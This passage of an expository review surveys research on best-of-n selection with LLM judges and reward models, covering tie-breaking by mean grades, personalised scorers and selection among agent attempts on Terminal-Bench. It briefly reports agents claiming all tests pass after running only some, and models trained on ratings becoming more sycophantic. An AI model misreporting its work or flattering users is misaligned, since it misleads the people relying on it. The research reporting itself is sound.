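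The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings over the whole data set, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. In the normal model, best-of-n captures a share of the oracle gain equal to the within-prompt correlation, which would be 27% here. Ties probably explain part of the remaining shortfall, since the judge gave the same score to both responses in 67% of pairs.

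In a test with pools of two, showing the judge both responses side by side raised the captured share from 21% to 61%.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported much better results from scoring each answer separately. The study used 200 medical and 200 science questions, each with a rubric of weighted criteria for a good answer. Two small models wrote the answers, and two judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 100. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the winner criterion by criterion.

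The chosen answer beat a single draw in all 32 combinations of model, judge, subject and pool size. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 draws to 17.2 points with 40. The pool's mean score stayed close to that of a single draw, so the gain came from selection and not from single draws that happened to score low.

Single answers averaged about 43 points out of 100, so even perfect answers would have added only 57. The judges therefore captured at least 30% of the oracle gain with 40 draws, and probably a good deal more, since 40 answers from a small model rarely include a perfect one. Over-optimisation had apparently not begun by 40 draws. The gain at that point was 2.2 times the gain at 4 draws, close to the 2.1 that the normal model predicts for a scorer that stays equally accurate at the top of the range.

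The judges had the same rubric as the grader, which specified what a good answer had to contain. Few users could provide such a rubric. The result shows what selection can do when someone has written criteria for each question. Landesberg's figure may be closer to what a judge achieves when it has to infer the criteria.

### Averaging a judge's own ratings

When a judge rates a draft, it computes a probability for every possible grade, but the software normally keeps only the most likely grade. This discards information that could often break ties. Suppose a judge gives one draft a 50% chance of a 5, 40% of a 4 and 10% of a 3, and gives another draft 40%, 30% and 30%. Both drafts get a 5, but their mean grades are 4.4 and 4.1, so the first draft ranks higher by mean grade.

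*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of responses with known human preferences. The mean agreed with people more often than the most likely grade did in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows the results for two judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, using grades from 1 to 9 and counting a tie as half right.

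| Judge | Most likely grade | Median grade | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 84.6% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.3% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from breaking ties. When responses were scored by their most likely grade, GPT-4o tied 17% of pairs. The mean grade picked the right response in 72% of those, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. Llama tied 35% of pairs, and breaking those ties accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points.

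The median did little better than the most likely grade because it is also a whole number, so it leaves many ties. A median of several judges' scores protects against one outlying rating, but when the grades are coarse, the mean separates close candidates better.

Asking the judge to explain itself before grading often reduced accuracy. Once the judge had written out one line of reasoning, its probabilities bunched around a single grade, so taking the mean helped less. Without the explanation, the mean was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that judges were usually most accurate when they gave the verdict before the explanation. These results may not apply to newer models that reason at length before every answer.

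Many providers don't reveal token probabilities, but users can ask for several ratings and average them. Ratings vary enough for this to be worthwhile. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that, over ten tries, even the best judges departed from their own most common rating about a quarter of the time. They also gave mostly ratings near the top of the scale, so small variations could easily change the winner.

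### How judge biases change the winner

A bias affects selection only if it helps some candidates in the pool more than others. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model, is mostly harmless when one model writes every candidate, because they all get the same boost. It matters when the pool mixes several models' outputs. It can also inflate measured gains when the judge and the final grader are related, as GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B are in Zhang's study. A further test provides some evidence against a large effect in that case. The judges also guided the writing of the answers step by step, and the unrelated Qwen judge led to higher grades in all twelve comparisons.

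The order of two candidates affects how a judge compares them, so Wang and colleagues ran every pair in both orders. Showing each pair only once gives an advantage to whichever draft is in the favoured position. Suppose a judge gives draft A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 45% when it comes second. Keeping only the two verdicts produces a tie, because each draft wins once. Averaging the probabilities gives A 62.5%, so A wins.

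Length is harder to handle because it varies within almost every pool and sometimes reflects real quality. When Wu and colleagues kept the longest of 30 drafts, the length-adjusted win rate was 3.5 points lower than with greedy decoding. But Ichihara and colleagues improved on best-of-n by subtracting a penalty that shrinks as a response gets longer, which favours longer responses. This rule matched or beat plain best-of-n in 14 of 15 combinations. Their grader was a reward model with no adjustment for length, so the scorers may have given detail too little weight or the grader may have given it too much, and only human ratings could show which.

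Correcting for length doesn't remove over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined models trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length during training did not stop quality from falling under strong optimisation, and may have made the fall worse.

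## Experiments on matching an individual user

A scorer trained on pooled preferences can measure the average taste perfectly and still pick the wrong draft for a particular person.

Suppose two people ask a model to compare phone contracts. The first works at a large screen and, given two drafts that differ only in whether they have a table, picks the one with the table 72% of the time. The second reads on a phone and picks it 35% of the time. Across both readers, the table wins slightly more than half the time, so a scorer that pools their choices rates drafts with a table a little higher. The results below assume that one draft in five contains a table.

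| Selection rule | Chance of a table, screen reader | Chance of a table, phone reader |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of ten drafts on whether to use a table | 2% | 2% |
| Best-of-10, pooled scorer | 89% | 89% |
| Best-of-10, scorer fitted to each reader | 89% | almost 0 |

For the phone reader, best-of-10 with the pooled scorer is worse than a single draw. The scorer rates tables only slightly higher, but best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a small difference is enough for a table to be chosen. The majority rule almost never returns a table, so it fails the other reader. A more accurate pooled scorer wouldn't help, since this one already describes the average preference correctly.

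### How much tastes differ

The gap between these two readers is realistic. Their tastes lie one standard deviation above and below the average that Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated from votes between pairs of responses on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. They had 128,317 votes, of which they used 115,396 for the estimates and held back the rest to test them. In their model, each response has a utility V for each user. It depends on the response's accuracy, thirteen features of its style and the model that wrote it, all weighted by the user's tastes. The chance that the user picks response A over response B is

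1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

Utility is measured in logits, and an output that leads another by one logit has a 73% chance of beating it. Users' tastes for each feature follow a bell curve.

| Feature | Average taste, in logits | Standard deviation across users | Users with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |
| A table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
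| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |
| A link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 48% |

Accuracy matters more than any of these, but mostly when a response is inaccurate. For a user with average tastes, a response that a judge model scores 7 out of 10 for accuracy beats one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but a response scored 10 beats one scored 7 only 57% of the time. So when every draft in a pool is reasonably accurate, style has a large effect on which one a user prefers.

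Fradkin and colleagues treated each vote as if it came from a different person, so they could estimate how widely tastes vary but not the tastes of any real individual. To study selection, they simulated 1,000 users, drawing each user's tastes at random from the estimated distributions.

### Choosing among ten draws for one user

The researchers built two candidate pools for each of 4,898 prompts. One held ten responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average utility of the ten they compared. The other held one response from each of the ten models. From each pool, they picked the response with the highest utility according to either the simulated user's own tastes or those of the average user. The table shows how often the user would prefer the pick to a single Gemini response.

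| Responses in the pool | Gemini draws, own tastes | Gemini draws, average tastes | Different models, own tastes | Different models, average tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 53% | 55% | 51% |
| 3 | 57% | 54% | 58% | 52% |
| 5 | 58% | 55% | 61% | 53% |
| 10 | 61% | 56% | 65% | 54% |

Selecting among ten Gemini draws by the user's own tastes adds 0.55 logits of utility, compared with 0.32 for selecting by average tastes. In the normal model described earlier, the ratio of the two gains equals the correlation between the average user's preferences and an individual's, which would be about 0.6 here. A scorer that is exactly right about the average user is therefore only moderately good for any one user. As in the forecasting experiments, the first few draws matter most, and selecting from five draws by the user's own tastes gives 80% of the gain from ten.

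Using different models helps only when the scorer reflects the individual user's tastes. The response chosen from ten different models beats the one chosen from ten Gemini samples 48% of the time when the scorer uses average tastes, and 55% of the time when it uses the user's own. Gemini is the best of the ten models for the average user, so the other nine add little to selection by average tastes. But a single user may prefer another model's style, and selecting by the user's own tastes returns a response from one of the other nine 71% of the time.

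Draws from one model differ enough to make selection worthwhile. Fradkin and colleagues had nine of the models answer 497 prompts five times each at a temperature of 0.7, and scored the responses by the average user's tastes. Of the variance in utility, 44% came from the prompt, 25% from differences between draws, 24% from how well a model suited the prompt, and 7% from the model's overall quality. No selection rule can use the prompt's share, because it is the same for every candidate, and differences between draws make up nearly half of the rest. When one model gives a better answer than another on a single try, much of its lead may therefore be due to chance.

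No real person judged any of these picks. The same estimates of users' tastes were used both to choose the responses and to grade them, so the 61% comes from a form of oracle selection, which assumes that the user's tastes are known exactly. A real scorer would have to estimate them and would do worse. But the preference model counts all unexplained variation in votes as chance, and a scorer that detected some of the reasons behind it could do better. The language models are also old now, so the comparison between own and average tastes is more informative than the exact win rates.

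### Learning tastes from a user's choices

Software can use Bayes' rule to estimate a user's tastes from past choices. It starts with a probability for each possible set of tastes and multiplies it by the chance that someone with those tastes would have made the observed choice. Suppose a user is initially equally likely to be the screen reader or the phone reader. If the user picks a draft with a table over an otherwise equal draft without one, the probability that they are the screen reader rises to 67%. If the user picks the table in four out of five such comparisons, the probability is 89%.

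Real comparisons reveal less about a user's taste, because two responses usually differ in many ways at once. Fradkin and colleagues simulated 40 rounds of feedback from each of 200 users. In each round, the user compared a response from the model that currently looked best for them with one from another model picked at random. Ten rounds closed 29% of the gap between choosing among the ten models by average taste and choosing by the user's own taste. Forty rounds closed 58% of the gap and brought the win rate to 60%.

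These results depend on the assumption that each user's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next, which the votes can't confirm. Some of the estimated variation between people may instead come from the same person wanting different things on different occasions. If so, a long history of a user's choices would help less.

Another approach is to ask the user about the candidate responses. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) show the user pairs of responses from a fixed pool and use the answers to find the user's favourite in a few comparisons. They assume the user's answers are consistent and error-free, which makes the search fast but lets one careless answer rule out a good candidate. *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (2026) collects feedback over time by returning one of several candidates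 for each request, recording the user's reaction and using that history for the next request.

### Steering against selection

A user who dislikes tables can say so in the prompt. Fradkin and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated users and 100 of the prompts. They turned each user's strongest preferences into at most four instructions, such as keeping the answer short or leaving out links.

| Method | Responses generated per request | Win rate against one unsteered Gemini response |
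|---|---|---|
| Steer Gemini | 1 | 68% |
| Choose a model for the user, then steer it | 1 | 72% |
| Select among ten models, unsteered | 10 | 65% |
| Select among six models, two unsteered responses each | 12 | 65% |
| Select among six models, one steered and one unsteered response each | 12 | 77% |

One steered response did slightly better than own-taste selection among ten models. It also appears to beat own-taste selection among ten unsteered Gemini draws. The 61% win rate for the Gemini draws comes from the larger set of prompts, but the two sets seem comparable because selection among ten models won 65% on both.

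Steering and selection work well together. The last two rows of the table involve the same number of responses, so the rise from 65% to 77% comes from steering. Fradkin and colleagues did not test selection among several steered draws from one model, which would be the easiest method for most users.

The 68% depends heavily on links, which account for 42% of steering's benefit over a fresh unsteered response. The taste model gives a link the same value whether or not it works. If links had no value, steering would win 61% of the time and selection among ten models 64%. The test also favours steering because the researchers wrote the instructions from the exact tastes they later used for grading. When they instead wrote instructions from tastes learned over 40 choices, steering kept 63% of its gain. A response steered for one user was no better than an unsteered one for other users, so the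 instructions did not simply improve general quality.

*FleetPilot* (2026) argues for steering on the grounds that selection is limited to what the pool contains. If every draft about phone contracts has a table, no scorer can find one that suits a user reading on a phone. But an instruction can't reveal which draft will turn out well. Fradkin and colleagues tested a rule on the prompts that the models answered repeatedly. The rule used each model's average utility over four draws, but not the response that the user would receive. It captured 65% of the gain from own-taste selection among ten models, and the other 35% came from seeing the actual responses.

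### Good matches that general scorers miss

Even if the pool contains a suitable draft, a scorer has to find it. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured how often general reward models find such a draft, using nine datasets with tasks such as writing a headline in a journalist's style or explaining why a product suits a customer. For each task, they gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, part of the user's history and had it write 64 candidates. They measured each candidate's similarity to a reference text for that user.

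Oracle selection, which picked the most similar candidate, kept improving up to 64 draws. The best of four general reward models achieved at most 23% of that improvement, and on the three question-answering datasets its picks were no better than a single draw.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao then trained a small ranker that reuses the generator's internal calculations:

1. The generator processes the request, the user's profile and each candidate. For each text, the researchers take the final layer's hidden state at the last token, a list of 3,584 numbers that the model uses to predict what comes next.
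2. They join the three lists and feed them into a network with about 3 million parameters, which outputs a score.
3. In training, the network learns to predict each candidate's similarity to the reference. The researchers rescale the similarities within each pool, so the network learns to distinguish candidates instead of recognising easy tasks.
4. For a new request, the software returns the candidate with the highest score.

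| Scorer | Share of the oracle gain with 64 draws |
|---|---|
| Best of four general reward models | −5% to 23% |
| Ranker, largest version (30 million parameters) | 12% to 66% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters, retrained on the same data | 22% to 70% |

The ranges cover the nine datasets. The ranker beat the general reward models on all of them, but the retrained reward model did even better. General reward models therefore seem to fail here because of what they were trained to reward, not because reward models can't do the task.

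### What word overlap measures

These tests measure similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the length of the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If the texts have m and n words and the longest shared sequence has L words, the usual score is 2L/(m + n).

Suppose a journalist's own headline is "Five ways to save on winter heating".

| Candidate headline | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L |
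|---|---|---|
| Five ways to overspend on winter heating | 6 | 0.86 |
| Ways to save on heating this winter | 5 | 0.71 |
| How to cut your energy bills before the cold sets in | 1 | 0.11 |

A headline with the opposite meaning scores highest. The last candidate might please the journalist as much as their own headline, but it scores close to zero.

Word overlap carries some information about a person's style, and the ranker also chose better candidates than the general reward models by BLEU, a measure it had not trained on. This is a real test because the two measures picked the same best candidate in only 12% to 37% of pools. But BLEU also counts shared words, so agreement between the two doesn't show that users would like the result. The oracle gain probably overstates what a scorer could achieve, since a journalist might have written a different headline on another day, and no scorer could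 predict the exact words. For the question-answering datasets, Gemini 3 Flash, rather than the user, wrote the reference to meet a list of the user's needs.

Whether the ranker learned individual tastes is also doubtful. When Ma, Zhang and Zhao gave it another user's profile on the three recommendation datasets, the average ROUGE-L of its picks changed by at most 0.0008. They explain that the generator had already been given the right profile, so the candidates were personalised before selection. The ranker could then improve the match by learning what such texts usually look like. In these experiments, most of the fit to the individual apparently came from steering.

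Prompting a judge with a description of the user also worked poorly, capturing only 1% to 2% of the oracle gain in the same recommendation tests. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports a similar failure when a small judge, Qwen3-4B, picked from 30 candidates in a knockout tournament. The judge agreed with the ROUGE ranking on 49.9% of pairs, no better than chance, and its picks scored 1.3% higher than random ones. A reward model trained for individual users improved the score by 15.5%. Both tests scored outputs by word overlap, so they don't show that users would have disliked the judges' choices.

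### Inferring what a user cares about

A personal scorer can also write down the user's criteria before it grades anything. P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model developed at Alibaba, receives a new request and a sample of the user's past choices. It writes a short description of what the user is likely to want for this request, turns it into weighted criteria, and scores the responses against them. The same person can therefore get different criteria for a quick factual question and a long conversation.

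The inferred criteria vary between runs, so the software repeats the process and averages the scores. It can also add the average score the model gives when using similar users' choices. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested how often the scorer picked the response a real user had preferred. The pairs of responses came from Arena and from PRISM, a project in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated models' responses. All the scorers in the table use an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

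| Scorer | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Prompted judge with the user's past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Reward model trained on pooled choices | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one scoring | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 scorings plus 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Most of the improvement over an untrained judge comes from learning what this population prefers in general. Personal information adds another five to nine points of accuracy on Arena and two to five on PRISM. If the normal model held for draws from one prompt, the rise from 63.3% to 68.1% on PRISM would increase the gain from best-of-5 by about a third, from 0.47 to 0.62 standard deviations. Data from similar users helps when added to the user's own choices but is a poor replacement for them. Increasing the number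 of similar users from 8 to 16 reduced accuracy on both datasets.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better a scorer does when it has the user's criteria. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each with a rubric of what the user needed from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it. Human raters gave both kinds of response high marks for general quality, but on the personal rubric the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

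Without the rubric or any information about the user, the best scorer picked the right response at most 75.9% of the time. With the rubric, accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%, partly because the rubric also determined how the two responses differed. A more realistic test used only the user's past questions. Adding them directly to a general reward model's input made it less accurate. When the researchers trained another model to infer a rubric from those questions, accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no user information.

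High accuracy on such pairs doesn't guarantee good best-of-n results. Ma, Gao and colleagues had six reward models choose among 16 responses from a very small model, then graded the picks with the users' rubrics. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the picks was only 0.26, and the reward model with the lowest accuracy made the second-best picks. Because the experiment covered only six reward models, the true correlation could be considerably stronger or weaker.

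### Simulated users and real ones

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a rare test with the people a system was meant to suit. The researchers invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which: the ordinary model, one given a description of the participant in its prompt, one trained further on everyone's pooled ratings, and one that also learned a separate set of numbers for each participant.

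| Version | How often participants liked its first response best |
|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with individual adjustment | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% |

After full conversations, participants rated the individually adjusted version only about 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one. Fradkin and colleagues' simulation suggests a much larger benefit from matching individual tastes. But Kirk and colleagues tested training methods rather than selection, and their method may have captured only some of the differences between people.

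Differences in the prompts may partly explain why prompting did poorly for Kirk and colleagues while steering reached 68% for Fradkin and colleagues. Fradkin and colleagues gave direct instructions about the response, whereas Kirk and colleagues gave the model facts about a person, such as age and employment, sometimes with a summary of past preferences. Their prompted versions also wrote shorter responses, which explains much of the poor result. Kirk and colleagues used small open models with simple prompts and expect prompting to work better on leading models.

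They then repeated the experiment using GPT-4o, now an old model, to simulate each participant from their profile. Its rankings of the four versions correlated almost perfectly with the human rankings across all participants (0.98 to 0.99), but matched individuals' rankings much less closely.

| Who predicts the participant's favourite of four | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Simulated user after its own conversations | 32.3% |
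| Simulated user shown the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

The last row compares each person's ratings of the four versions with the same person's ranking of them, based on the same conversations. The ratings and ranking disagreed about the person's favourite almost a third of the time, so it is risky to treat a user's answers as free of error. The simulated users were also far more sensitive than real participants to the order in which the versions were listed. After their own conversations, they ranked the version listed first as best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last only 7.2% of the time, whereas real participants slightly favoured the last position.

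Simulated users of this kind can therefore show which method works best on average, but not whether it picks the right response for a given person. Fradkin and colleagues simulate users as sets of numerical tastes estimated from real votes, rather than as characters played by a language model. This avoids the order effect but still assumes that tastes persist. PRISM-X gives that assumption some support, since 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still described them. However, stated preferences may be steadier than choices. The version a participant wrote to first or most was their stated favorite in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

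A scorer trained on a person's choices can learn to favour flattery. In PRISM-X, training on ratings made the models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to praise and agree with the user. Participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher, even after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length. Best-of-n with a scorer trained on such ratings would probably favour the more flattering drafts.

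## Experiments with agents that act over many steps

The outputs compared so far were finished texts or numbers, and discarding one wasted only the computation that produced it. But an agent's actions have lasting effects. If an agent deletes a file on its third step, every later step happens without that file. Anyone who applies repeated sampling to an agent therefore has to decide whether to select among complete attempts or single actions.

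Most of the evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks, such as repairing a compiler or configuring a web server, that an agent carries out by typing commands. Hidden tests check the final state of the machine, so every attempt either passes or fails.

### Selecting among attempts or among actions

In trajectory-level selection, an agent attempts the whole task n times. A selector, which is a model that compares candidates, then reads the trajectories and picks the best. Each attempt needs its own isolated environment, because attempts that shared one would overwrite each other's work. Benchmarks can supply these environments, but they are often unavailable in everyday use. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent working on a user's own computer has only that one machine.

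Turn-level selection needs only one environment. At each turn, the model proposes several actions from the same history, the selector picks one, and the software runs only that action. The drawback is that the selector has to predict what each action would do, whereas a selector that compares finished trajectories can use the recorded results.

Turn-level and trajectory-level selection raise the success rate in different ways. Suppose a task takes 40 turns, and each turn carries a 2% risk of a mistake that the agent can't recover from. A single attempt then succeeds 45% of the time. If turn-level selection halves the risk per turn, the success rate rises to 67%. Trajectory-level selection leaves each attempt's success rate at 45%, but at least one of three attempts succeeds 83% of the time. The selector then has to pick a successful attempt.

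Bhandari and colleagues prove when turn-level selection helps. Take the value of an action to be, roughly, the chance that the agent completes the task if it takes that action and then continues without selection. Let g be the expected gain in value from always picking the best of the proposed actions instead of a random one, and ε the expected loss from the selector's failure to pick the best. The overall improvement is

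E[g − ε] / (1 − γ)

where the average runs over the situations that the agent reaches with selection, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of turns over which the gains add up. Suppose four proposed actions have values of 60%, 50%, 50% and 20%. A random pick is worth 45% on average, so g is 15 points. A selector that picks one of the 50% actions has an error of 10 points and still gains 5. If it picks the 20% action, it loses 25. Selection can therefore help without finding the best action, as long as it avoids bad ones often enough.

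### Why a sequence of actions has no median

Like essays and plans, sequences of commands have no natural order, so they have no median. Combining the most common action at each step doesn't work either, because each action depends on the ones before it. Suppose three of five attempts rename a settings file and then replace it in three different ways, while the other two copy the file and then edit the original. The most common first step is to rename the file, and the most common second step is to edit it under its old name, which fails because no file has that name anymore.

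The central candidate avoids this problem because it is one complete attempt, but finding it requires a measure of similarity between trajectories. Two attempts can run nearly the same commands yet leave the machine in different states, or they can reach the same state through different commands.

An early alternative was to vote on one action at a time. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, found that when a model wrote five Bash commands for the same request, exact-match voting had no winner 86% of the time. The commands "ls -ltr" and "ls -trl", for example, do the same thing but count as different votes.

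Their replacement, soft self-consistency, scores each proposed action by the probabilities the model gave to the action's tokens, and takes the action with the highest score. The score can be the mean, the minimum or the product of those probabilities. For a command whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, these scores are 0.67, 0.3 and 0.22. The table shows success rates with CodeLlama-34B, which is far weaker than current models.

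| Rule | Bash commands | Online shopping | Household text game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 27.1% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Majority vote, 10 draws | 28.7% | 18.0% | 20.5% |
| Soft self-consistency, 5 draws | 28.2% | 24.0% | 22.7% |
| Soft self-consistency, 10 draws | 30.0% | 24.6% | 25.2% |

The soft rule did better than the vote on all three tasks, although the shopping test had only 50 requests and the gap on Bash was smaller than the variation between runs. The method is best-of-n with the generating model as its own scorer, so despite its name it doesn't measure agreement among the draws. When it scores draws by the product, it comes close to a vote, because it picks the draw that would get the most votes if the model wrote a very large number of commands.

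### Scoring finished trajectories

Later work mostly gave up on consensus and tried to build better scorers. The method of Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, shows a model two trajectories side by side and asks for a grade for each on a 20-point scale. As with the averaged judge ratings described earlier, the score is the mean over the grades the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. Kwok and colleagues also repeat the evaluation and split it into separate criteria:

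R(x, τ) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) · φ(v_g)

Here x is the task, τ is the trajectory, C is the number of criteria and K is the number of repeats. The model gives grade v_g with probability p, and φ turns that grade into a number. For coding tasks, the three criteria are whether the trajectory meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

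The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score pairs of Terminal-Bench trajectories, one passing and one failing, and measured its accuracy. Accuracy rose from 73.1% with one grade token to 77.5% with 20, and from 74.7% with one repeat to 77.5% with 16. Scoring on a single criterion gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, and using all three criteria together gave 78.3%.

An ordinary judge that kept only its most likely grade tied 27% of pairs, while the averaged score left no ties. In one pair, both attempts had sped up a database query, but only one had checked its output against the original database. In 100 evaluations of this pair, a judge with a five-point scale preferred the right attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. The averaged score on the 20-point scale was higher for the right attempt 77 times and for the wrong one 23 times. Breaking the five-point judge's ties at random would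 have picked the right attempt about 56 times.

However, the accuracy figures may overstate how much avoiding ties helps across many pairs. Kwok and colleagues count a pair as right only if the passing trajectory scores higher, so every tie is an error. In one test, GPT-5.5, which doesn't reveal its token probabilities, gave whole-number grades from 1 to 10. In a variant, Gemini 2.5 Flash read GPT-5.5's reasoning and supplied the averaged score. The last column shows the accuracy each method would achieve if a coin toss settled its ties.

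| Scoring method | Right | Tied | Right after coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number grade, one evaluation | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% |
| Averaged score, one evaluation | 80.1% | 0% | 80.1% |
| Whole-number grade, 16 evaluations | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% |
| Averaged score, 16 evaluations | 81.2% | 0% | 81.2% |

The averaged score has no advantage by this measure, whereas in the chat experiments, breaking ties with the mean grade improved accuracy.

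### The pivot tournament

Comparing every pair of trajectories becomes expensive as the pool grows. Twenty trajectories form 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number with what they call a probabilistic pivot tournament:

1. Arrange the trajectories in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. Each trajectory appears once in the first position and once in the second, which offsets a judge's preference for one position.
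2. Take the k trajectories with the best average results as pivots.
3. Compare every other trajectory with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. Return the trajectory with the highest average result over all its comparisons.

With 20 trajectories and three pivots, this takes at most 20 + 3 × 17 + 3 = 74 comparisons. Each comparison splits one point between two trajectories. Trajectory i receives 1/(1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j))) and trajectory j receives the rest, where R_i and R_j are their scores. Because scores run from 0 to 1, a trajectory can earn at most about 0.73 points per comparison.

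On pools of 20 Terminal-Bench trajectories, a random pick passed 52.6% of the time. Comparing every pair raised this to 67.4%. Using three pivots gave 66.2% with about a third as many comparisons, and using one gave 65.8%. Most of the gain apparently comes from rejecting clearly bad attempts, which doesn't require a precise ranking of the good ones.

The main experiments used smaller pools and stronger agents.

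| Benchmark | Pool | Pass@1 | Selected | Oracle selection | Share of oracle gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software bugs) | One attempt each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

On Terminal-Bench, selection added about three of the eight solved tasks that perfect selection would have added. On SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 is the average across three models. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8% alone, so selection scored 1.4 points higher than that model. On MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records, choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

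RoboRewardBench tests only the scorer, which compares two videos of robots following an instruction and picks the one showing more progress. With the open model Qwen 3.6 35B, the averaged score was right on 87.4% of pairs, compared with 70.8% for the same model as an ordinary judge. This is evidence that the scoring method also works on video, but it doesn't show how much robots would gain from choosing among their own attempts.

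### Checking the delivered result

A transcript may not show whether the work is right. An agent can report that all tests pass after running only some of them. The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore inspects the files and programs that each attempt leaves behind:

1. A model lists what the task requires. It sees the task and a description of the starting state, but nothing from the attempt, so the agent's own account can't narrow the requirements.
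2. Another model looks for gaps in the list, such as a result that would meet every requirement and still fail the task.
3. Further models propose a check for each requirement, run it in a copy of the final environment and review the evidence.
4. Ordinary code combines the evidence into one of five verdicts, from "verified" down to "refuted". The attempt with the best verdict wins, and violations of the task's optional requirements help to separate equal verdicts.

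Sun and colleagues compared this system with Kwok's method on five recorded attempts at each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Both used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. Every attempt had passed on 50 tasks and failed on 3, so the choice of attempt could affect the result only on the other 36.

| Selector | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed pools |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna reading transcripts | 74 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash reading transcripts, using token probabilities | about 78 | about 28 |
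| gpt-5.6-luna checking the results | 80 | 30 |
| Oracle selection | 86 | 36 |

The scoring rule favours the system that checks results. Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if a passing attempt was among those tied for first place. If one passing and one failing attempt are both "verified", the task counts as a success, but a user who picks one at random gets the failing one half the time. Ties are much more likely with five verdicts than with continuous scores. Twelve ties between one passing and one failing attempt would be enough to erase the system's lead of six tasks.

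Sun and colleagues also criticise the transcript scores for bunching, with 77% between 0.45 and 0.55. These scores are probably tournament results. If so, the bunching is partly due to the points formula, which keeps every result between 0.27 and 0.73.

The system failed in six pools because of problems with its direct checks. In two, it approved a failing attempt because its checks relied on files that the agent had produced. In two more, it rejected the only passing attempt after reading one clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks, one of which needed an image model that wasn't available in the test environment.

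Direct checks can also find errors that the benchmark misses. One task asked for a fast program to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. The benchmark had passed the program, but the system tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which it returned a wrong vector. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it looks more like a numerical bug that the benchmark didn't test for, since the matrix had entries of about 10²³ beside entries close to 1. The system kept the failing input, so anyone can repeat the check, which isn't possible with a score of 0.52.

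Extra computation can also go into correcting a single attempt instead of drawing several and selecting one. When the agent got feedback from the same checks while it worked, it solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long.

### Selecting every action

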